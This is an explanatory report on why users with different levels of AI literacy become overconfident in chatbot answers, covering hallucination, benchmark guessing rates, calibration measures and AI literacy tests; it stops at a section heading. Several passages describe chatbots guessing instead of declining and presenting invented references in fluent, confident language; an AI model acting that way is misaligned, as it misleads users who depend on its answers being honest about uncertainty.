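# Why people with different levels of AI literacy become overconfident in text written by generative AI

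## Overconfidence in chatbot answers and three proposed causes

Generative AI text is text that a language model writes in reply to a request, such as an answer from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People are overconfident in this text when their confidence exceeds its accuracy, for example when they feel 90% sure of a set of answers but only 70% are right. Researchers often attribute this overconfidence to low AI literacy, a lack of the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and critically evaluate AI systems. People who know a good deal about AI, or think they do, can also be overconfident, and the causes may differ between the two groups.

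Straub, Schaschek and colleagues (2024) at the University of Würzburg in Germany reviewed the research literature in *Fantastic AI text generations and where to trust them* and named three critical factors: AI literacy, the difficulty of detecting misinformation in generated text, and a lack of transparency and explainability. Transparency is how much a system discloses about itself and the reliability of its answers. Explainability is how much a user can learn about why the system gave a particular answer. Judging whether these factors cause overconfidence requires some knowledge of how chatbots go wrong, a precise definition of confidence, and a way to measure it.

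### How a chatbot comes to state falsehoods

A language model builds an answer out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model uses the user's request and the text written so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting how passages continue in a huge collection of writing. Further training shifts the probabilities towards answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

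Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened. If the training text mentioned the bridge often, the model gives one year nearly all the probability, and that year is probably right. If the text hardly mentioned the bridge, the model still has to complete a sentence that begins "The bridge opened in", so it spreads the probability over many years that would be plausible for that kind of bridge and picks one. The sentence has the same grammar and tone in both cases, because the model learned how to write about bridges from text about thousands of others. Readers usually don't see the spread of probabilities, which might have warned them that the year was uncertain.

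A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In a typical case from 2023, the psychiatrist Robin Emsley asked ChatGPT for literature on a topic they had been discussing, and three of the five plausible-looking references it produced were false. Chatbots in 2026 often search the web or work through intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives them better material, but they still generate the final answer token by token. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as true content, and that users can come to mistake polish for reliability.

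A model could also answer that it does not know, but test scoring gives developers a reason to train it to guess instead. A test that counts only right answers gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

### How often leading models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with a test of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy to tell models apart. The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

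The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It takes all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and gives the share on which the model answered wrongly, where it could have declined or answered in part:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

A rate of 50% therefore means that the model guessed wrongly on half of the questions it could not answer, not that half of its answers were false.

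On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both OpenAI models run at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models that autumn differed more than tenfold in how often they guessed.

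Users mostly see definite answers, so the share of those answers that are wrong matters more to them. For four models, this share can be estimated from the published figures, assuming the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong and ignoring partial answers.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
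| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48% | about 2% | 4% | about 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer, but it can answer so many that its definite statements are wrong less often than those of Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon gives no definite answer to about half of the questions, and almost all of its definite answers are true. A user who has learned from one chatbot how far to believe a definite statement would badly misjudge the statements of another. Error rates for everyday requests are probably lower, because these questions are hard and the revision of the test removed easy ones.

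Such figures go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and by November it was 59% for Astra's successor. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) had found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on the test, giving barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a version of the test on which most models do worse. Many of the experiments on overconfidence used models from 2023 to 2025, so their participants judged less accurate text than users see now.

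### Trust, reliance and three objects of confidence

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Someone can trust a chatbot and never use it, or distrust it and still paste its answer into an email to meet a deadline. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented, which is overreliance regardless of how much the lawyers trusted the model. Underreliance can arise when people see a machine make mistakes and then ignore its accurate recommendations too, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion.

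Ibrahim and colleagues note that people's behaviour towards a system only loosely reflects their attitude to it, because they also rely on it to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a user may correctly believe that an answer has a 90% chance of being right. If checking it would take ten minutes and repairing an error would take an hour, the user would lose only six minutes on average (a tenth of an hour) by not checking. The user therefore sensibly accepts the answer, and one time in ten accepts something false, which is overreliance without overconfidence. Researchers who record only whether people followed wrong advice cannot distinguish this user from one who thought the answer was certain.

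Confidence, in the sense that matters here, is a judgement of how likely something is to be right, and in work with a chatbot it can have three different objects:

- the chatbot's answer ("this is probably true")
- one's own work done with the chatbot ("my essay is good", "I got eight out of ten")
- one's own ability to judge answers ("I would notice if it were wrong")

People can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Imagine an analyst who takes 100 answers from a chatbot, 20 of them false. She knows that about one in five is false, so her confidence in the answers is right. But she also believes that she spots nine errors out of ten, so she expects to remove 18 false answers and leave two in her report. In fact she spots half of them, and ten remain. She is overconfident in her own ability to judge the answers and, as a result, in her report. Knowing more about AI could correct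 people's overconfidence in a chatbot's answers but leave their overconfidence in their own judgment unchanged, or even increase it.

Studies ask about confidence in different things. In the experiments with law-school test questions, for instance, people estimated their own scores after working with ChatGPT. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) treated confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself separately. Metacognition is the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking and performance. Participants who took the AI's advice gave more detailed responses, probably because its output was wordy, but they did not check the output thoroughly and missed key information. The added detail in such a response is easier to notice than the missing information, which makes it hard for people to judge their own work with a chatbot, even if they judge the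 chatbot itself accurately.

### Overestimation, calibration and discrimination

Three measures describe how well confidence fits accuracy. Overestimation is how far a person's average confidence exceeds their accuracy, or their estimated score exceeds their actual score. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. For example, when a well-calibrated person gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of those answers are right. Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are on average.

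Suppose that a chatbot gives ten answers, seven of them right, and that users state their confidence in each.

User A rates her confidence in each of ten answers at 70%, and seven of the answers are right. Her average confidence equals the true accuracy, so her overestimation is zero. She is also perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers she rated at 70% are right. But she cannot tell which three are wrong, so her discrimination is zero.

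User B is 95% confident in each of the seven right answers and 85% confident in each of the three wrong ones. His average confidence is (7 × 95 + 3 × 85) ÷ 10 = 92%, which is 22 points too high because only 70% of the answers are right. His discrimination is perfect, since he rated every right answer higher than every wrong one, but his calibration is poor because none of the answers he rated at 85% is right.

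A third user, C, shows why zero overestimation does not guarantee calibration. He gives 100% to five answers, of which three are right, and 40% to the other five, of which four are right. His confidence is 40 points too high on the first five and 40 points too low on the other five, so the errors cancel in the average.

A common way to measure discrimination is to pair each right answer with each wrong one, here 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence. Ties count as half. A score of 50% is chance level.

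| User | Average confidence | Overestimation | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 points | 50% |
| B | 92% | 22 points | 100% |
| C | 70% | 0 points | 38% |

The measures matter because a poor score on each requires a different remedy. If a general warning that chatbots make mistakes lowered user B's confidence by 22 points on every answer, he would give 73% to the right answers and 63% to the wrong ones. He would no longer be overconfident, but his ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would not change. The same warning would make user A underconfident by 22 points and still not show her which answers to check. She needs a way to identify the three false ones. User B could already find every error by rechecking the answers he feels least sure about, but he is so confident overall that he sees no need to.

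Overestimation also depends on the model, because it is the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy. If people feel 80% sure of answers from an old model that is right 60% of the time, they overestimate by 20 points, but if they feel equally sure of a newer model that is right 85% of the time, they underestimate by five. A large overestimation measured with a 2023 model could therefore shrink or disappear with a current one, unless people's confidence has risen along with accuracy. Discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, does not change automatically with the model's accuracy, but a newer model's errors may be harder to spot.

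### The Würzburg review

Lisa Straub, Myriam Schaschek, Christoph Tomitza and Axel Winkelmann presented their review at Wirtschaftsinformatik 2024, a conference on business information systems. They wanted to protect users from misinterpreting AI output, and planned to do so with a standardised information structure that websites could integrate. Information systems researchers use the term "artifact" for something they build to solve a problem, such as this structure. The literature review was the first step, meant to establish what causes overconfidence and which issues a solution would have to address. Straub and colleagues described the paper as research in progress, and did so again when it reappeared in 2026 as a nine-page chapter in a Springer volume, with "overtrust" among its keywords.

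In a structured literature review, researchers generally search for publications using fixed terms, select among them by stated criteria and sort their contents. The group drew its three factors from such a review and recommended that developers consider them when designing a solution. The review deals with how users perceive human-like output and how far they trust it, so the overconfidence it describes is in the chatbot's answer. The three factors may not apply to people's confidence in their own work or in their ability to judge.

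The review continued earlier work by the same four people. In *What is the Minimum to Trust AI?*, Tomitza, Schaschek and colleagues (2023) set out requirements for a system that would help users assess generated text and expose unfounded reliance on wrong answers. They combined a literature review with two international surveys, and reported that the surveys confirmed requirements for human protection, human support and the veracity of content. They also found a demand for verification by humans, and argued that users need clarity about generative AI and its provider. They published their survey supplement on 21 June 2023, less than seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so their respondents were judging a technology that was new to most people.

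The requirement analysis, which Tomitza and colleagues republished as a book chapter in 2025, traces overestimated trust to miscalibration. This explains little, because miscalibrated trust is trust that does not match the system's reliability, which is close to what "overestimated" already means. The cause of the mismatch still has to be found. Surveys can establish what users say they want from an assessment system, but a test with right and wrong answers is needed to show whether the system would bring their confidence closer to the accuracy of the answers.

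### Three factors of different kinds

The three Würzburg factors are properties of different things. AI literacy is a trait of the user. The difficulty of detecting misinformation is mainly a property of the text, though it varies with what the reader knows about the subject. Transparency and explainability are properties of the system, and its developer can change them quickly for all users at once.

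The causes can also act through one another. A notice that a chatbot is often wrong about recent events helps only readers who understand it, so the effect of transparency may depend on literacy. Literacy, in turn, may lower confidence by making false statements easier to detect, which in the example of the ten answers would improve discrimination. It may instead only teach people that errors are common, which would reduce overestimation without making the errors easier to detect.

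The proposal also has a gap. All three factors describe something users lack: knowledge, a visible sign of error, or information from the system. A lack of information explains why people's confidence is inaccurate, but not why it is too high. User A cannot detect a single false answer, yet she does not overestimate at all. Someone who knows nothing about chatbots, and whom the system tells nothing, could just as well expect it to be wrong most of the time. Something else has to raise confidence, and fluent, assured language is an obvious candidate. Users' ignorance and the system's opacity would then only allow that language to have its effect. Straub and colleagues come close to this idea when they name human-like output as the setting of the problem, but they do not include it among the three factors.

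Ibrahim and colleagues propose a broader scheme. Similar to the Würzburg list, it groups the influences on overreliance into characteristics of the model, the design of the system, and the user's cognition and experience. They connect these to three judgements the user makes: how likely the model is to be right, how likely the user is to be right without it, and what is at stake. The three Würzburg factors mostly concern the first judgement, and none of them would explain why a user with little faith in her own answer may defer to a chatbot she thinks is mediocre. However, the broader scheme is a synthesis of other people's studies, and covering more influences does not mean it has been tested more thoroughly.

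### What would show a cause

A literature review can collect proposed causes of overconfidence and show which ones researchers mention most, but it cannot by itself show that any of them causes overconfidence. Ten papers may name poor AI literacy because they all measured it or because they cite one another. Any support a review gives for a causal claim comes from experiments in the studies it covers.

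Survey evidence has a related weakness. If a survey finds that people with low AI literacy are more confident in chatbot answers, the cause may be their low literacy, or it may be that they are older, know less about the subjects they ask about, or use an older free model that makes more errors. Confidence in chatbots could also cause low literacy, since people who already believe whatever a chatbot writes have little reason to learn how it works. The choice of literacy measure matters too, because self-ratings and test scores can rank the same respondents differently.

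Experiments that change one factor at a time and compare participants' confidence with their accuracy provide better evidence. Researchers assign participants to groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance in traits such as age and education. Participants then judge answers that the researchers have already checked, and say how confident they are in each. All three Würzburg factors can be tested this way. To test literacy, researchers can teach one group how language models work and give the other an unrelated lesson. To test the text, they can write a true and a false version of the same answer, one with an obvious slip and one without. To test transparency, they can tell one group, but not the other, how often the system errs.

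Researchers need to compare trust with accuracy to tell whether a warning helped. If a warning lowers everyone's trust by a fifth, the result may be an improvement, as it was for user B, or a new error, as it was for user A. To detect a change in discrimination, researchers also need separate trust figures for right and wrong answers.

To find out whether causes differ between people who know little about AI and people who know a lot, researchers also have to apply the same change to both groups and compare its effects. Suppose that an error-rate notice cut overestimation by 20 points among people with low literacy and by two points among people with high literacy. A lack of transparency would then be a major cause of overconfidence in the first group and almost none in the second. If the notice had the same effect in both groups, that would point to a shared cause. The comparison would still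 be only partly experimental, because researchers can randomly assign people to an hour's lesson about language models but not to ten years as a programmer, and people who choose that career differ from others in many ways besides their knowledge of AI.

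## What AI literacy is and how it is measured

Some researchers measure AI literacy by asking people to rate their own abilities, while others give them a test. The two methods often sort the same people differently into low and high literacy groups, and the choice of method can determine whether AI literacy appears to increase or reduce overconfidence.

### The definition and its four parts

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) defines AI literacy as the competencies that enable people to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it effectively, and use it as a tool at home, at work and online. Long and Magerko drew these competencies from 150 documents, including university syllabuses, AI textbooks and opinion polls. In their view, people need to know how to use a computer before they can become AI literate, but not how to program one.

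One of the competencies is knowing which problems AI handles well and which are harder for it. Long and Magerko expected this knowledge to help people decide when to trust AI, which is the main reason to think that literacy reduces overconfidence, but they did not test the idea. The knowledge also goes out of date. In 2020 they wrote that humans were still better at most tasks involving creativity, and someone who still believed that today would underrate AI.

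In 2021, Ng and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and divided AI literacy into four parts, which many later instruments follow:

- knowing and understanding AI, for example that a language model builds text by predicting what comes next
- using and applying it, for example choosing what background information to put in a request
- evaluating and creating with it, for example checking an AI summary against the original document
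- ethics, for example recognising that a hiring program can repeat the biases of past hiring decisions

The ability to evaluate AI is the part of AI literacy most directly related to overconfidence, but not every scale measures it. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) compared 16 scales and found that their developers agreed on including technical understanding, social impact and ethics, but disagreed on whether creating and evaluating AI are part of literacy. A high score may therefore not show whether someone can judge a chatbot's answer.

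### What generative AI adds

The definition and the four parts predate ChatGPT. *Generative AI Literacy* (Zhang and Magerko, 2025) reviews 100 publications and gives 12 guidelines on what users of generative AI need to understand.

A chatbot picks among several likely tokens as it writes, so its answer to the same question can vary from run to run, whereas a simple spam filter always gives the same verdict on the same message. Someone who gets a right answer today may get a wrong one tomorrow, so a single success is weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable on the subject. Zhang and Magerko cite research in which users nonetheless generalised too far from individual responses.

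The answer also depends on how the request, or prompt, is worded. Good prompting involves stating the task clearly, giving context and revising the request based on the output. The users in that research experimented unsystematically and instructed the model as they would a person.

Finally, users have to check text that reads well whether or not it is true. Zhang and Magerko cite a rule from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture: it is unsafe to use ChatGPT when correctness is critical and the user cannot verify the answer. The rule is easy to learn, but people can apply it only if they know what they can verify. The analyst who overestimated how many errors she spotted would have wrongly concluded that it was safe for her to use ChatGPT.

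### Questionnaires on which people rate themselves

Of the 16 instruments in Lintner's review, 13 rely on self-ratings. One of them is SNAIL, which Laupichler, Aster and colleagues (2023) present in *Development of the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy"*. It is for people without formal training in AI or computer science. Respondents rate their agreement with 31 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Fourteen statements concern technical understanding, such as the basics of machine learning. Ten concern critical appraisal, such as recognising the risks and weaknesses of AI, and seven concern practical application. One practical statement is that the respondent can give examples of encountering AI in daily life.

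*Medical students’ AI literacy and attitudes towards AI* (Laupichler, Aster and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 377 students at two German medical schools using SNAIL. More than 90% of them had never taken a course on AI. On average, students at the two schools rated their technical understanding at 2.9 and 2.5, but their critical appraisal at 5.0 and 4.8. These ratings may be accurate, since people can know about the risks of AI without knowing how it works, but they don't show whether the students would notice a false answer. The survey also included the statement "I consider myself among the top 10 AI researchers in the world", and the researchers excluded seven people who agreed with it at least in part.

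A self-rating of AI literacy partly measures confidence. Psychologists call people's belief that they can do something self-efficacy, and Lintner found it so hard to separate from self-rated AI literacy that the review included scales for both.

### Tests with correct answers

*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test for university students, which has 20 multiple-choice questions covering the four parts of literacy. One question asks what a token is, and the wrong options include a user's identifier and a reward for contributing data. Another asks how a student should treat information from a language model when working on an assignment. The correct answer is that the information is not necessarily more trustworthy than internet sources and that the student should check it against other credible references.

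In a pilot with 200 students, 70% correctly answered the question about checking a model's answers. Only 27% knew that a language model generates text by predicting the next word, barely more than the 25% expected from random guessing. At least 43% of the students therefore knew that they should check a model's answers without knowing how it produces them. It is less certain that they would do so in practice, because checking takes more work than picking the right option in a test.

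GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below the student average and less precise for high scorers, so it can identify people who know little but is poorly suited to separating a well-informed student from an AI engineer. Some of its questions are also outdated. According to the answer key, a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately because its training data end at a certain date. Many chatbots now search the web, so a person whose answer is marked wrong may know more about current systems than one whose answer is marked right. Jin and colleagues expected the test to need updating.

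### How closely self-ratings and test scores agree

Researchers who gave both kinds of instrument to the same people found that the results hardly agreed. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed the literature on such measures and pooled three studies of German-speaking adults, all of which used versions of MAILS, another self-rating questionnaire. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed working and trainee teachers in Taiwan, and *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026) surveyed first-year students at the University of Louisville in the United States.

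| Participants | Source | Correlation of self-rating and test score |
|---|---|---|
| 120 German-speaking adults | Verí | .21 |
| 514 German-speaking adults | Verí | .04 |
| 2,131 German-speaking adults | Verí | .05 |
| 288 teachers | Zhang and colleagues | .07 to .24, depending on the parts compared |
| 212 engineering students | Das and colleagues | .07 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between people's self-ratings and their test scores, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Even the highest correlation in the table, .24, means that self-ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores.

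Verí's pooled correlation was .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156, which includes zero. This is thin evidence for an exact figure. All three studies came from one research programme, and the largest, which dominates the result, reported a correlation and a significance level that are inconsistent if all 2,131 people took part in the comparison. Without that study the estimate rises to .11, which is still low, but two studies are too few for a precise estimate.

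Unreliable tests seem to explain little of the mismatch between test scores and self-ratings. The 11 GLAT questions that Das and colleagues kept had an internal consistency of .53, and test developers usually want at least .70. However, the standard correction for unreliability in both instruments would raise their correlation only from .07 to about .11. In two of the studies that Verí pooled, the tests also correlated at .58 and .59 with another knowledge test, far more strongly than with self-ratings.

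Questionnaires and tests may also cover different topics, so Zhang and colleagues designed theirs around the same four parts of AI literacy. A typical self-rating statement was "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." A typical test question asked which classroom task called for setting a chatbot's "temperature" high, which makes its output more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming ideas for a game. Self-ratings and test scores were still only weakly correlated. Teachers' ratings of their ability to evaluate AI correlated at .10 with their scores on questions about evaluating what it can do.

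### Which measure predicts performance with a chatbot

Jin and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure on a practical task. The 83 students, who had medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds, first took GLAT, rated their own ChatGPT literacy and completed a test of how well they read charts. They then interpreted charts of how two nurses had worked during a simulation, writing a short analysis and answering six questions. They did this first alone, then with new data and help from a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

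The researchers then estimated how each measure related to students' scores with the chatbot, holding the other measures constant. Students one standard deviation higher on GLAT, roughly the distance from the middle of a class to its top sixth, scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the task. Self-rated literacy had a slightly negative relation (−0.16) that was not statistically significant. The GLAT result narrowly reached significance (p = .040). A current model might also make fewer mistakes for a literate student to catch. Jin and colleagues did not measure confidence, so they could not show that students with high GLAT scores judged their own work more accurately.

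Self-reports can be more useful when they are about habits. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire about how critically people think when they use AI, including whether they verify what they read. People who scored higher judged the truth of claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based system.

### Use, expertise and education

Frequent use of AI can raise people's opinion of their literacy without raising their test scores. Das and colleagues divided their students by how much they had used generative AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the more experienced half rated their literacy at .68 and scored .55 on the test, while the others rated theirs at .60 and scored .60. The difference in test scores was small, and the 11 test questions included the outdated one about financial markets. If the share of students who gave the official answer to that question was 30 percentage points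 lower in the experienced half, because they had seen chatbots search the web, it would account for more than half of the gap. The study is therefore better evidence that using AI raises self-ratings than that it lowers knowledge.

Expertise in the subject of an answer is also separate from AI literacy. In the experiment with the nursing charts, skill at reading charts predicted the score with the chatbot independently of GLAT, and somewhat more strongly (0.32 against 0.22). A lawyer who knows nothing about language models may recognise an invented court case at once, while an AI engineer who knows that models invent cases may not. In the terms of the earlier example, the engineer's knowledge may only lower average confidence, without improving discrimination as the lawyer's does.

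General education does not guarantee AI literacy either. Almost all the Taiwanese teachers had a bachelor's or master's degree, but their test results varied widely. Education may still affect the scores, because careful reading and skill at ruling out wrong options help on multiple-choice tests. Researchers who compare high and low scorers in the general public without controlling for education could mistake an effect of schooling for an effect of AI literacy.

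### A high self-rating and a low test score

An office worker who uses a chatbot every day might give himself six out of seven on an AI literacy questionnaire because he drafts letters with it faster than his colleagues do. On GLAT, a 20-question test, he might get only seven questions right, about half the average student's score. He might think that a language model works by summarising web pages and that its answers are generally more trustworthy than internet sources. Researchers would count him as literate if they used the questionnaire, but illiterate if they used the test.

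Both instruments may be working as intended. He may be good at drafting letters, which GLAT hardly covers, and he may be comparing himself with colleagues who know even less. Zhang and colleagues also object that some GLAT questions, such as those about tokens, may test whether people know technical terms. But his belief that a chatbot is more trustworthy than other sources matters more than not knowing a term, because it could directly make him overconfident in the chatbot's answers.

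Suppose a study includes 100 people, 25 for each combination of high or low self-rating and high or low test score. The invented figures below show how much each group overestimates a chatbot's accuracy, in percentage points.

| | High test score | Low test score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High self-rating | 12 | 28 | 20 |
| Low self-rating | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Average | 8 | 22 | |

When researchers measure literacy with the questionnaire, the people classed as literate overestimate by 20 points and the others by 10, so literacy seems to go with more overconfidence. When they use the test, literate people overestimate by 8 points and the others by 22, so literacy seems to go with less overconfidence. Both findings are correct for the same 100 people. The contradiction would disappear if self-ratings and test scores agreed closely, because almost no one would be high on one and low on the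 other.

Zhang and colleagues found that self-ratings and test scores did not match for many of the 288 teachers they studied. They classed 43 teachers as having high self-ratings and low test scores for the sample, and another 59 as having low self-ratings and near-average test scores. When they analysed teachers with and without earlier AI literacy training separately, they found self-ratings that were too high for the test scores only in the trained group. The teachers had not been assigned to training at random, so the training may not have caused this difference.

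The two kinds of measure may also relate in opposite ways to how people view AI. Laupichler and colleagues found that medical students who rated their AI literacy higher had more positive attitudes towards AI. In a study of 800 Israeli adults that Verí reviews, people who scored higher on certain kinds of AI knowledge, including knowledge about its effects on society, trusted generative AI less. The type of measure may not explain this difference, since a positive attitude is not the same as trust and the participants came from different populations.

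Self-ratings may also be linked to overconfidence even if AI knowledge has no effect on it. People who judge themselves generously will tend to agree that they use AI well and to expect good results from work they did with it. To separate this tendency from the effect of knowledge, researchers need to give the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a knowledge test, then compare those with equal test scores but different self-ratings.

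## Why people who know little about AI trust its answers

The usual explanation for overconfidence among people with low AI literacy is that they do not know how a chatbot produces text, so they cannot tell where it is likely to go wrong. Instead, they judge an answer by its appearance, such as a tidy layout, or by a general belief about machines, such as that computers rarely make mistakes. Both cues raise their confidence because chatbots write well and computers have a good reputation.

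Knowing little about AI could make people doubt a chatbot just as easily as trust it, so the argument requires evidence that people lack this knowledge and that those who lack it tend to believe the chatbot.

### Mistaken ideas of how chatbots work

Most US adults don't know how a chatbot produces its answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults, run by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Only 28% knew that a chatbot answers by guessing which words should come next. 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. About half knew that generative AI can make things up.

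Each mistaken idea leads people to expect the wrong kind of error. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a database may expect its answers to be missing or out of date, but not invented, because a database returns either a stored entry or nothing. The analysis suggests that the database idea leads to unwarranted trust. This is plausible, but it is inferred from people's beliefs about how chatbots work, without comparing how much they trust the answers.

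Using chatbots does not seem to correct these ideas. Among regular users, 27% chose the right explanation and 44% chose the database explanation. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people lacked words for how chatbots work and so used human terms such as "thinking" and "reading".

People who cannot judge a particular answer may rely on a belief about the whole system. One participant in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* attributed her confidence to the amount of work that had gone into ChatGPT. That belief gives her the same reason to accept false answers as true ones, so it raises her confidence without helping her tell them apart.

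### Low test scores and willingness to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in seven studies that people who know less about AI are generally more receptive to it, meaning more willing to use it. In four polls, 64% to 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurer said they would target customers with higher AI literacy.

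The first study compared 27 countries. It measured literacy with an index of AI talent based on job titles, programming activity and coursework. It measured receptivity with a 2021 survey that asked whether people agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. On average, agreement was about six percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score of another, or just under four points lower after adjusting for human development. This is weak evidence about chatbot users, because the number of AI specialists in a country is a poor measure of what other citizens know, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

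The other six studies tested individuals. Three used 25 multiple-choice questions that the researchers developed from teaching materials and other sources. The other three used 17 questions written by Claude and ChatGPT, one for each of Long and Magerko's competencies. The questions cover topics such as training data, privacy and sensors, but not how a language model writes or whether it invents facts, so someone could score high and still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

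The correlations below, calculated from the published test statistics, show the size of the link in five of these studies. A negative correlation means that people with lower scores were more willing to use AI.

| Participants | Measure of willingness | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for four writing assignments | −.23 |
| 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool | −.28 |
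| 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks | −.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI | −.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks | −.19 |

The strongest of these links accounts for only about 10% of the variation in willingness to use AI, and the weakest for about 0.5%. Many people with low scores were reluctant to use it, and many with high scores were keen.

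The link is also less certain for chatbots than for other tools. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the data on past use, which Tully and colleagues had averaged over five kinds of tool. Lower literacy was clearly associated with more use of image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the association was significant when the analysis controlled for the same traits as Tully and colleagues had (p = .010), but not when it controlled for a different set (p = .387).

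### Seeing AI as magical

Tully and colleagues explain that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it can seem magical to them. Some tasks seem to need human qualities. For example, predicting whether people will find a joke funny seems to need a sense of humour. People who know about pattern matching can see how a machine might do this without one, but people who don't may find it magical and feel awe, which makes them want to use AI more.

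To test this, the researchers asked the 1,006 US adults how much they agreed with seven statements, including "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower literacy scores agreed more. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between literacy and willingness was accounted for by seeing AI as magical. The estimate was roughly 10% to 30%, which left most of the link unexplained. In the study of general readiness to adopt AI, the path through magic and then awe was about as large as the whole link, but the link was very small.

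A mediation analysis of this kind cannot show that seeing AI as magical makes people more willing to use it, since people who already like AI may be more likely to call it magical. A supplementary experiment tried to change how people thought about AI. In it, 1,032 people were told that AI-generated music was either enchanting and magical or practical and efficient, then asked how likely they were to use AI to write a birthday song for a friend. Lower AI literacy was associated with greater willingness after the magical description (r = −.12) but not significantly after the practical one (r = −.06). However, the difference between the two correlations was far from significant (p = .382).

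Differences between tasks provide better evidence. Across the 26 tasks, the link was weaker for tasks that people considered objective or less dependent on distinctly human qualities. In the last study, Tully and colleagues randomly assigned 1,006 people to one of two sets of ten tasks from the same fields. One set called for human qualities and included writing an opinion piece for a news outlet and counselling dying patients. The other included checking facts and sources for a news outlet and analysing medical test results. With each additional correct answer on the literacy test, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale for the first set, but 0.08 points higher for the second.

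This reversal may extend to factual questions, because asking a chatbot for a fact is more like checking sources than counselling the dying. If it does, people with low AI literacy would be less willing than others to rely on AI for facts. It may not, because a chatbot replies in conversation, which could make even a factual answer seem to require human understanding.

### Willingness is not confidence

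Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, which people can have without believing that its output is accurate. They also tested whether people with low literacy were more willing because they thought AI was more capable, and found that this did not explain the difference. In the study of general readiness, people with lower literacy rated AI as less capable of tasks such as writing a news article or driving a car. In a follow-up with 203 people, literacy was not significantly related to how capable they thought AI was of the 26 tasks.

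This result does not rule out overconfidence either. Someone may doubt that AI can fly a plane and still believe everything a chatbot writes about tax. None of the seven studies showed participants answers of known accuracy and asked how likely each was to be right. The undergraduates could choose to rely on a chatbot's essay by submitting it as written, but a student might do this to save time rather than out of trust in the text. In a summary for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, Tully and colleagues warn that people with low literacy may overestimate what AI can do, but the capability ratings they collected do not support this warning.

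### Children judging ChatGPT's wrong answers

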